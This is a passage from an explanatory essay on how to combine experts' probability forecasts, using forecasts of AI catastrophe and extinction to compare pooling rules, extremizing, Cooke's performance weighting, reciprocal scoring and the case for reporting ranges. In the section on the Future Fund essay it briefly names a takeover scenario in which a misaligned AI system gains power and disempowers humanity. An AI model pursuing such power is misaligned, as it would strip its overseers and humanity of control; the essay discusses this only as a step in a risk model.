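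For forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, the logarithmic pool improves on the forecasters' average logarithmic score by 0.095, whether or not the catastrophe happens. The linear pool improves on it by 1.87 if the catastrophe happens but by only 0.006 if it doesn't. The logarithmic pool is therefore the better choice for a reader who wants the largest guaranteed gain on this score.

### Why no rule has every good property

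Another way to choose between rules is to list the properties that a good one should have. Three seem especially natural:

- If everyone gives the same probabilities, the pool should give them too.
- The answer should not depend on whether you pool before or after merging events, such as extinction and lesser catastrophes.
- The answer should not depend on whether you pool before or after everyone learns the same new fact.

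All three rules satisfy the first requirement for a single event, but the second is harder to meet. In the example below, three invented forecasters divide the risk of an AI catastrophe into extinction and lesser catastrophes.

| | Extinction | Lesser catastrophe | Sum of the two | Any catastrophe, pooled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 9% | 10% | |
| Ben | 5% | 1% | 6% | |
| Cleo | 10% | 20% | 30% | |
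| Linear pool | 5.3% | 10% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Median | 5% | 9% | 14% | 10% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.9% | 6.1% | 10.0% | 12.7% |

Only the linear pool gives the same chance of a catastrophe both ways. The medians don't add up because Ben's forecast is the median for extinction, while Ana's is the median for lesser catastrophes and for any catastrophe. Published medians can have the same problem, since a group's median for extinction and its median for catastrophe may come from different people. The logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasts for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to one, so its answer depends on how finely you divide the outcomes.

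The linear pool fails the third requirement. Suppose Ana says 20% and Ben says 0.12%, and then both learn of an AI accident that was five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each should multiply their odds by five, which takes Ana to 55.6% and Ben to 0.6%, for a mean of 28.1%. But if you average their original forecasts first, you get 10.1%, and multiplying those odds by five gives 35.9%.

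The results differ because updating the pooled forecast also changes how much weight each forecaster gets. Ana thought the accident more likely than Ben did, so her forecast gets more weight once the accident has happened. The logarithmic pool gives 8.0% in either order. For a single event, the median of an odd number of forecasts also gives the same result in either order, because multiplying everyone's odds by five leaves the same person in the middle.

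Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that if the result depends on whether experts learn a relevant fact before or after their forecasts are pooled, somebody could manipulate a panel's answer by choosing when to reveal that fact. Similarly, if merging events changes the result, whoever writes the questions could change the answer by splitting or combining outcomes.

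No reasonable rule can satisfy all three requirements. The proof combines two theorems. The first is that, with at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that respect unanimity and make each event's pooled probability depend only on the forecasts for that event. Dietrich and List credit this theorem to papers from 1980 and 1981. They note that the condition on events is equivalent to requiring that an event's pooled probability stay the same when someone adds or removes other events.

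By the second theorem, a linear pool is unaffected by the order of pooling and updating only if one person has all the weight. *Opinion Pooling*, by Elkin and Pettigrew, traces this result to a 1964 paper. So the only rule that meets all three requirements is to copy a single forecaster. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the theory as it stood at the time.

The three requirements conflict only when there are at least three possible outcomes. The logarithmic pool meets all three on a single yes-or-no question considered alone, because there are no outcomes to merge. The conflict appears when a reader also wants probabilities for extinction, lesser catastrophes and neither that are consistent with one another.

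Even the first requirement is open to doubt. Suppose several experts each started with a much lower estimate and raised it to 90% because of private evidence. Dietrich and List argue that the group's probability should then be above 90%, because the group knows more than any one member. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss an example from Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident of a drug dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of it. Intuitively, this should make the first doctor more confident, but every rule in the table above would give a number between 96% and 97%.

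### Why averages are underconfident, and when to extremize

Another defect of the linear pool is that it can be underconfident even when the forecasters are calibrated, as Ana and Ben were in the example of 100 events. Their mean forecast was 30% for 20 events, half of which happened, and 5% for the other 80, none of which happened. Calibrated forecasts of 30% and 5% for these events should have a Brier score of about 0.08, but the mean scored 0.06. It was underconfident in the sense that it was more accurate than its own probabilities implied.

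Krüger shows that the gap is always twice the average disagreement, which was 0.01 in this case. The factor is two because disagreement makes the pool both less confident and more accurate. Ranjan and Gneiting had shown in 2010 that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts for yes-or-no events is underconfident.

The result assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated. If forecasters are overconfident, the average of their forecasts may be roughly calibrated or still overconfident. Nobody knows whether forecasts of extinction from AI are calibrated, so a reader can't assume that their mean is too cautious.

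Whether an average needs correcting also depends on whether the forecasters have the same information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives a simple example. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and somebody picks one at random and flips it. Two people who each see it land heads once should put the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should still be 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the combined forecast should be 4/5. Their individual forecasts are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only those forecasts can be right in both.

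Averaging makes sense if forecasters are all measuring the same thing with random errors. Satopää and colleagues consider this implausible for most forecasting, and think people usually disagree because they have or use different parts of the available information. In that case averaging wastes some of the information, and you can often improve the result by extremizing, which means moving the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1. One common method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one.

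How much to extremize an average forecast depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average needs little extremizing when the forecasts come from a close-knit team, and a lot when they come from very different sources. Participants in the main AI-risk studies shared arguments in teams or read the same material, so the case for extremizing their average is fairly weak.

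The size of the correction can change the answer a great deal. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post about these methods, reports an estimate that the best power for one data set lay between 1.161 and 3.921. Applied to the logarithmic pool of 20% and 0.12%, the lower value turns 1.7% into 0.9%, and the higher one turns it into about one in eight million. People can fit the power to past results when the outcomes of forecasts are known, but they can't do this for human extinction because there are no past results to use.

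Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a different correction, the beta-transformed linear pool. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) gives its formula as B(Σwᵢpᵢ), where the wᵢ are the weights and B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with two adjustable parameters, α and β. When both equal one, the formula gives the ordinary linear pool. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that when they are equal and larger than one, the transformation raises probabilities above 50% and lowers those below. With both set to 2, for example, it turns 10.1% into 2.8%. The parameters are usually fitted, again, to past outcomes.

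Moving forecasts away from 50% isn't always right. Ana and Ben's mean of 30% should have been 50%, so extremizing would have made it worse. Their mean was too close to 10%, the share of events that happened overall. Unequal values of α and β could correct for this, but only if whoever chose them knew where the forecasters had started from.

### Combining independent evidence

If forecasters begin with the same probability and then each learn something different, you can combine their evidence by multiplying it. Suppose that everyone starts with odds of o₀, and that two forecasters' separate evidence takes them to odds of o₁ and o₂. The first forecaster's evidence has multiplied the odds by o₁/o₀ and the second's by o₂/o₀. Someone with both pieces of evidence should apply both factors, which gives

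combined odds = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) = o₁o₂/o₀.

Suppose the two forecasts are 15% and 20%, or odds of 0.176 and 0.25, whose product is 0.044. If both people started at 50%, each found evidence against the event, and together they have more of it than either has alone. In this case o₀ is 1, so the combined odds are 0.044, a probability of 4%. But if both started at 1%, each found strong evidence for the event. Then o₀ is 1/99 and the combined odds are 4.4, a probability of 81%.

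The same two forecasts can support 4% or 81%, depending on where the forecasters started. Any average of the two lies between 15% and 20%, so it can be far too high or far too low. If both people started at about 17.4%, one found evidence against the event and the other found equally strong evidence for it. The evidence cancels, and the answer is 17.4%, the same as the logarithmic pool gives.

Dietrich and List call this method multiplicative pooling. They recommend it when each person's evidence is private, and geometric pooling, another name for the logarithmic pool, when everyone has the same evidence. Between those extremes, where some evidence is common to part of the group or the private evidence is correlated, neither rule is right. (Dempster's rule also combines evidence by multiplication, but it doesn't require each source to give a single probability.)

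Most AI-risk forecasters are in between. They share most of the public evidence but may have started from very different views. Using the formula on their published forecasts would therefore count the same evidence many times. The example is more useful as a warning against considering only how closely forecasts agree. When two people independently arrive at 15% and 20%, it matters a great deal whether they started out thinking the event was almost impossible or as likely as not.

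### The dispute over the geometric mean

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 15%, held an essay competition to find arguments that might change that estimate. One entry, which tried to "dissolve" much of the risk with statistics, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The questions followed a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe happens only if every step in a series occurs. The steps include AI proving hard to align with human aims and a misaligned system gaining enough power to disempower humanity.

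An estimate that ignored the disagreement about each step put the risk at 18.7%. A simulation then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The essay gave the geometric mean of their odds, 1.6%, as its best estimate.

The essay is right that multiplying uncertain probabilities gives a lopsided distribution. One very low answer makes the product low, and high answers elsewhere can't offset it, because no answer exceeds 100%. But this doesn't show that the overall probability of catastrophe is low.

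If half of 1,000 planets have a 50% risk of catastrophe and the other half have a 0.1% risk, about 250 will have a catastrophe, nearly all in the first group. Someone who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should therefore put the risk at 25%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.1%, and anyone who accepted bets at that price would expect to lose badly. The essay describes its simulated results as possible worlds, so the arithmetic mean is the correct way to average them. It also reports that the simple average of the simulated risks was close to the Future Fund's estimate, and notes that people could dispute whether 1.6% was a fair betting price.

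More generally, the simulation could not have lowered the risk much by itself, because when the answers for different steps are drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, apart from random variation. Uncertainty about each step spreads the results out without changing their arithmetic mean. Most of the fall to 1.6% came from using a different kind of average.

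Another problem, which the author acknowledged, is that drawing the answers independently gives too low an average if people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. Suppose Ana gives each of two steps a 90% probability and Ben gives each 10%. Ana's overall probability is 81% and Ben's is 1%, so their mean is 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives four possible products, 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, with a mean of only 25%.

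The geometric mean can still be a sensible way to combine real people's forecasts, which are opinions about one world, if the forecasters have seen the same evidence and their errors are roughly symmetrical in log odds. The arithmetic mean is better if the forecasters fall into camps with incompatible theories and the reader thinks one camp is basically right but doesn't know which.

The 20% and 0.12% forecasts seem closer to the second case, because they came from a study designed to bring together people who disagreed about the danger. For a panel whose forecasts are scattered but don't form clear camps, the logarithmic pool or the median is easier to defend.

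### A number that nobody holds

Pooling can also produce a probability that nobody in the group believes. Ana says 20% and Ben says 0.12%, so averaging them gives 10.1%. If the group priced bets at that probability, Ana would think the bets too cheap and Ben would think them far too expensive. Elkin and Pettigrew list avoiding such regrets among the properties a group might want, but no single number can satisfy both Ana and Ben.

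The objection is stronger against some uses of pooling than others. Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise, which a group uses to act together while its members keep their own opinions, from a consensus, which every member is supposed to adopt. It would be false to call 10.1% the consensus of Ana and Ben, but using it as a compromise misrepresents neither of them, as long as the reader also reports their two forecasts. The reader can also adopt 10.1% as their own probability, even if Ana and Ben don't share it.

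It also matters that the numbers being averaged are degrees of confidence. A 10% chance of catastrophe means that the reader is 10% confident a catastrophe will happen, not that the outcome will fall somewhere between survival and catastrophe.

Quantities are different. Experts are split, for example, over how many actors will have the most advanced AI in 2035. If one expert expects about 3 and another about 60, both consider the average of 31.5 unlikely. A linear pool of their full distributions preserves the disagreement by giving half the probability to numbers around 3 and half to numbers around 60, with little in between. Averaging the experts' percentiles instead would put most of the probability near the middle. Krüger notes that averaging percentiles generally gives a less spread-out distribution than a linear pool does, which helps when the linear pool is underconfident but is a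 drawback when the experts hold two incompatible views.

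## The case for weighting experts by track record

A reader can test forecasters instead of weighting them all equally. Large disagreements are a reason to test them, because experts who contradict each other often enough can't all be well calibrated.

Suppose Ana and Ben each give ranges for many quantities, and each is 90% sure that any given range contains the true value. If both are calibrated, each misses on 10% of the questions, so at most 20% of the questions have a miss by either. Whenever their ranges don't overlap, at least one of them has missed. If their ranges don't overlap on half of the questions, we know without seeing any answers that one of them must be wrong at least a quarter of the time. An equal-weight average gives the overconfident person as much influence as the other, and we can only find out which of them is overconfident by checking their ranges on questions with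 known answers.

### How Cooke's classical model works

The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the best-known method for weighting experts by track record in 1988. Cooke calls it the classical model, after classical hypothesis testing, because it treats each expert as a hypothesis that data can reject. Volcanologists, engineers and health agencies have used it.

The analyst begins by writing calibration questions, typically ten, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Ice-sheet experts, for example, had to estimate how much ice Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost on average in 2009/10.

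For each question, an expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over 20 questions, a calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5th percentile, nine in each of the middle bins and one above the 95th percentile.

The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit this pattern. If pᵢ is the expected share of true values in bin i, and sᵢ is the actual share over N questions, the test statistic is

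2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

If a calibrated expert answers many independent questions, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the test's p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would fit the pattern at least this badly by chance.

An expert can pass this test by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. The analyst takes an interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, with a 10% margin at each end, and compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over that interval. If rᵢ is the share of the interval's length that lies in bin i, the score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ). The score is zero for an even spread and rises as the range narrows, by about 0.6 each time the range halves.

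An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score, but is zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst usually tries every possible cut-off and keeps the one whose combined forecast scores best on the calibration questions. The final forecast is a linear pool of the experts' distributions with these weights.

In the example below, three invented experts have answered ten questions. Ben's ranges are about half as wide as Ana's, and Cleo's about a tenth as wide.

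| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in each of the four bins | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Product | 0.341 | 0.111 | 0.005 |
| Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

For Ana, the test statistic is 20 × (0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)), or 1.50, which gives a p-value of 0.68. Cleo's information score is five times Ana's, but her calibration score is almost 400 times lower. Calibration scores often differ by several orders of magnitude and information scores by a factor of only two or three, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

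Suppose the three also estimate the chance that a sea wall will fail, and Ana says 2%, Ben 10% and Cleo 60%. The equal-weight average is 24%, while the performance-weighted average is 4%. But with only ten questions, a single result can change the weights a lot. If one of the true values above Ben's 95th percentile had fallen below it, his calibration score would have been 0.31 and his weight 50%.

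In theory, the cut-off also ensures that an expert who wants the highest expected weight does best in the long run by stating what she believes. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether experts also have a reason to be honest on each question. They may not, because the calibration score only counts how many true values land in each bin. Ana had no true values below her 5th percentile. If one had landed there instead of in the next bin, she would have scored 0.83. An expert who suspects she has had too few surprises could therefore gain by giving a range she knows is wrong, though she would find it hard to exploit this without knowing the answers.

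*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) justifies scoring answers as a set by comparing two invented weather forecasters, who each spread their forecasts over ten levels from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it always rains when the forecast is above 50% and never when it is below. The second has the better Brier score, 0.083 against 0.168, and Cooke considers this a defect of such scores because that forecaster's probabilities are badly off. But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would want the second forecaster. The classical model is designed to find people whose stated uncertainty is trustworthy, and they aren't always the people who know most about what will happen.

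### How well it has worked outside AI

Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies between 2006 and March 2015 had acceptable calibration scores. An equal-weight average gives the other experts just as much weight.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights on the same 33 studies. They scored each combination as they would an individual expert, by multiplying calibration by information. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of the studies, but the comparison favors them because they were tested on the same questions used to set them.

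For a fairer test, they set the weights with 80% of a study's calibration questions and scored the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of performance weights winning at least that many would be about 0.001. But the performance-weighted score was typically only 1.44 times the equal-weight score, compared with 3.36 times when the same questions were used to set the weights and score the result.

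The advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On questions that had not helped to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecasts had about twice the information score of the equal-weight ones, but their calibration score was only 75% as high. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a large study of food-borne disease, similarly found that equal-weight combinations tended to be better calibrated, while performance-weighted ones were more informative. Someone who needs a best estimate may welcome the narrower range, but someone preparing for a rare disaster could reasonably prefer the wider one.

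There is also evidence that doesn't rely on the model's own score. Colson and Cooke cite Eggstaff and colleagues, who analyzed 62 studies and made 75 million predictions from different splits of the questions. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median 74% of the time. The predictions reuse the same questions many times, so they provide far less evidence than 75 million independent tests would.

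Clemen was the first to test performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng repeated the test on more studies. They found that performance weights did significantly better across 28 studies, but found no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

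Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because each removal shifts weight toward whoever did worst on the removed question. In his example, one expert always gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another always gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two have equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If you remove one tail, the first expert looks four times as likely to be right and gets 80% of the weight. The forecast for heads becomes 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, so the removed tail gets only 32%. Removing a head has the same effect in reverse.

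The reply is correct, but the bias is largest when experts have done about equally well, as in this example. If one were clearly better, a single toss would hardly affect the weights. Cooke also shows that in a real study, of how radioactive material disperses in the air, one expert's weight could range from 41% to 100% depending on which of the 23 questions was removed. This supports his complaint about Clemen's test, but it also means an expert's influence can depend heavily on which questions the analyst happened to ask.

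Performance weighting can also fail in a particular study. In the study Colson and Cooke label San Diego, performance weights easily beat equal weights on the questions used to set them, but scored less than half as well as equal weights on the held-out 20%. Neither the number of experts nor the number of calibration questions predicted where the method would work. The best predictor was the best expert's calibration, which makes sense because weighting can't help much if nobody on the panel is good.

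High weights can also go to unexpected people. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 calibration questions, and two surgical residents, still in training, together received 93% of the weight. Across a set of patient descriptions, the pooled estimate of the chance of death within 30 days ranged from 21% to 63% with equal weights and from 12% to 51% with performance weights. The residents may have judged their uncertainty better than the others, but the performance-weighted result depends almost entirely on two people.

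### What weighting did to forecasts of ice-sheet melt

A study of sea-level rise shows how weighting experts by track record affects a wide spread of forecasts. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked 22 experts how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Existing models represented some important processes poorly, and satellites had observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years. At workshops in the United States and Britain in 2018, the experts gave percentiles for snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and ice discharge into the sea under warming of 2°C and of 5°C.

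The experts also answered 16 calibration questions. Two experts had misunderstood what the study was asking for, which left 20 to score. Bamber and colleagues report calibration scores ranging from 0.52 down to about 0.00000001. Only eight experts scored above 0.01, and the best two received 58% of the weight. The cut-off with the highest combined score would have kept only those two. Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 instead so that more experts would count, which lowered the combined score only from 0.49 to 0.48.

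The table shows how many centimeters the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100 with 5°C of warming. The first two rows assume that the ice processes are independent, while the last two use the experts' judgments of how the processes are related.

| Combination | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 experts, equal weights | 12 | 81 | 177 |
| Best two experts, performance weights | 1 | 51 | 130 |
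| Eight experts, equal weights | −1 | 46 | 179 |
| Eight experts, performance weights | −1 | 43 | 170 |

Using only the best two experts instead of all 20 lowered the median by 30 cm and the 95th percentile by 47 cm. Weighting the eight who passed the test by performance changed the median by only 3 cm. So deciding whom to exclude probably mattered much more than the exact weights of the rest.

Testing the experts moved the whole forecast down and narrowed its range by about a fifth, from 165 cm for all 20 experts to 129 cm for the best two, but planners still had a wide range to prepare for. The published result for 5°C was a median of 51 cm and a 95th percentile of 178 cm. These figures include about 8 cm from ice loss continuing at its 2000–2010 rate.

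An objection to an earlier ice-sheet study by Bamber and Aspinall also applies to this one. In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, De Vries and van de Wal (2015) pointed out that the experts in the earlier study had disagreed strongly, and argued that the lack of consensus should be an essential part of the analysis. In their own reanalysis, they averaged the experts' percentiles.

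*A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) replied by testing that kind of average on the 33 professional studies. The average failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of them, because averaging percentiles tends to produce overconfident ranges. This is a good argument against averaging percentiles, but it doesn't answer the complaint about disagreement. A reader who sees only a weighted forecast can't tell whether the experts agreed. The 2019 study partly solves this by also plotting each range from the eight experts it used.

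### Scoring forecasts whose outcomes come too late

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-run forecasts, can score a forecast without knowing the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, split skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. If everybody expects the other group to research the question carefully and report an accurate answer, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

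Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can have more than one stable outcome. Suppose three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and get a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all do serious research and agree on 500 million, or all write down zero without doing any research. In either case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that the second outcome is no longer stable if all the forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard, and believe that hard work leads everyone to the same answer.

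For AI risk, the second assumption is the doubtful one, because people have worked hard on the question and reached very different answers. If Ana believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 1%, she maximizes her payment by reporting 1%. The same incentive can make her ignore evidence that she thinks the others won't have. To counter this, Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But sharing information doesn't remove the incentive to misreport for a forecaster who thinks the other group has seen all the evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion.

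Experiments on short-run questions have been encouraging. Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, telling the first that prizes would depend on the true answers, the second that prizes would depend on superforecasters' answers, and the third that winners would be drawn by lot. The first two groups' best estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. When the comparison included the percentiles people gave, the first group did slightly better than the second.

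This shows that predicting superforecasters' forecasts is a good substitute for predicting the truth when superforecasters are accurate, as they were in that experiment, but it can't show that their forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, though the difference averaged only 15%. Although the teams ranked the policies similarly, their combined median forecast in August 2020 was 280,000 deaths for the year, well below the actual number of almost 379,000.

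In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about existential risk. The prizes in the 2022 tournament gave participants a reason to think carefully, but also to move toward what they expected others to say. As a result, the forecasts may have been closer together than the participants' real beliefs.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy introduced in 2017, also asks each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer it, but it then picks the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes, while the average prediction was that 75% would. "No" is then surprisingly popular, and it is right, because the capital is Harrisburg. The people who know this also know that many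 others don't, so they expect "no" to be rarer than it is.

The method thus favors people who know something and realize that others don't, and it can find the truth even when most of the group is wrong. But a close-knit group with a shared mistake can produce the same pattern of answers. Suppose 30 people out of 100 share an unusual theory and answer "yes", expecting 20% of all answers to be "yes". The other 70 answer "no" and expect only 10% to be "yes". The average prediction is 13%, but 30% answer "yes", so the method picks "yes" whether or not the theory is true, and members of the group gain influence by repeating its view.

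The method also picks an answer instead of estimating a probability. If forecasters gave extinction an average probability of 8% and expected the others to average 5%, the method, applied literally, would select extinction as the answer. At most, the gap suggests that people who think they have special insight are more worried than the rest.

### When performance weights can be trusted

A reader who prefers the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 to the AI experts' 3% is using an extreme form of performance weighting that gives the experts zero weight. Colson and Cooke note that selecting the superforecasters also gave zero weight to 98% of the participants in the project that first identified them. Whether this kind of weighting is justified depends mainly on how similar the test questions are to the question that matters.

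Cooke's first study with his colleagues found that experts' scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict their scores in their own field. The ice-sheet study could include questions about measured changes in real ice, which are closely related to the quantities being forecast. No questions with known answers are that closely related to human extinction. The superforecasters' geopolitical questions were only distantly related to it, and questions about next year's AI systems are closer but still concern ordinary events.

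Weighting by track record also requires enough questions. Cooke calculated how often an overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, would get a better calibration score than a perfectly calibrated expert. This would happen 24% of the time with five questions and 14% with ten.

Small probabilities take far more resolved questions to test than moderate ones. Suppose Ana gives 1% to each of many unlikely events, Ben gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. Ana's forecasts would fail a test at the 5% level only after about 300 independent events, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. No panel has answered 300 comparable questions about potential catastrophes.

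Finally, weighting by track record works only if skill lasts. Colson and Cooke's test shows that experts who do well on some questions tend to do well on others from the same session. Analysts could check the forecasts themselves in only a few studies, where the quantities of interest later became known. Weighting forecasts about 2100 also assumes that the experts who best judge the next few years will best judge the following decades, even if the technology changes in ways that make their present knowledge useless.

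## The case for reporting a range instead of one number

Pooling and performance weighting both reduce many forecasts to one. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), the climate researcher David Keith argued that this is often a mistake when experts have different models of how a system works. He pointed out that a panel of experts isn't a random sample. If 60% of 1,000 randomly chosen voters support a candidate, about 60% of all voters probably do. But if 15 out of 16 scientists accept a theory, that doesn't make it 94% likely to be true.

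The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's guidance on uncertainty, which Keith helped write, cites his essay. When experts differ, the guidance often favors working out what each expert's view would imply before combining the views. An average is unnecessary if every view leads to the same decision, and if the views lead to different decisions, it hides this from the person who has to decide.

### Experts with different models

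In 1995, Morgan and Keith published interviews with 16 climate scientists. Each scientist gave a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the amount the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. All but one gave broadly similar answers. Suppose that in a similar case 15 experts expect 3°C and one expects 0.3°C. The mean is 2.8°C, and a reader who saw only the mean would not learn that anyone expects almost no warming.

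The scientists disagreed far more about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator. They did not even agree on whether it would grow or shrink.

*Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* (Morgan, 2003) gives an example closer to a real decision. Morgan and colleagues built a computer model of the climate and the economy with parts that users could replace, and used it to estimate the probability that a particular carbon tax would do more good than harm. The estimate ranged from 15% to 95%, depending on the model's structure. A government that saw only the midpoint, 55%, would not know that the case for the tax depended on which model was right.

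In another study with the same model, the researchers varied four assumptions about energy, including whether companies would discover new oil and gas and whether clean technology would become cheaper with use. Across nine versions, average emissions in 2100 without controls ranged from 25 to 75 billion tonnes of carbon. Someone who sees the nine results separately can investigate the assumptions that matter most. Morgan also suggests being less precise as a forecast extends further ahead, with a detailed model for the first few years, a rougher one after that, and only upper and lower bounds for the distant future.

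Ranges that a committee agrees on can be too narrow. In 2005, researchers asked 24 experts how much airborne particles cool or warm the planet. The US Climate Change Science Program compared their answers with the range in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Even when it interpreted the IPCC's range generously, 13 experts gave a 5th percentile below the range and seven gave a 95th percentile above it.

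Some climate researchers combine experts' views instead of keeping them separate. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, accept that any estimate of climate sensitivity involves subjective decisions, and offer a framework for combining several experts' judgments fairly. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* gives a practical reason for combining views in medical forecasts. Analysts often need to feed one distribution into a larger model that has other uncertain inputs. If a different panel of five experts supplies each of four inputs, keeping every view separate takes 5⁴ = 625 runs of the model.

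### Whether to use extinction probabilities at all

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability can be based on past cases, on a well-tested theory or on personal judgment. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no theory is precise enough to replace the missing cases. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and nobody can check how well they judge such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need a better justification than this before restricting what people may do.

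The argument that forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to use doesn't show that the risk is small. It applies to a forecast of 0.12% as much as to one of 20%. It also applies to a range between them, because both ends are personal judgments too.

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, disagrees strongly with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but in *Science and speculation* (2026) she shows more sympathy for their argument than most people who share her concerns do. She compares science to a court. Courts exclude rumors even though rumors carry some information, because a system that admitted them would be easy to abuse. She thinks that if governments relied less on established science, the result would more likely be vaccine bans and other harmful policies than well-designed rules for AI.

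Such strict standards cause delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and Cotra estimates that scientists took about another 80 years to reach a consensus. AI is changing much faster. In 2025 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI.

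Cotra therefore thinks the usual standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed". She hopes that researchers can still reach a consensus in time, partly by seeing whose predictions come true. In her reply, she treats expert probabilities as a reason to gather evidence quickly, even if they are too speculative to justify a law.

The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) objects in *The problem with P(doom)* that even an accurate probability might not help anyone decide what to do. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still useless for strategy, because the company had not considered that people would do much of their computing on laptops and game consoles.

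A range has this problem as much as a single number does. An official who hears that the risk of extinction is between 0.12% and 20% still doesn't know how it might happen or what would prevent it. Harford sees more value in forecasting smaller disasters, because people can observe whether they happen and perhaps learn something about larger ones. He describes a new project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance that AI causes the largest of these harms at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

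### Sets of probabilities

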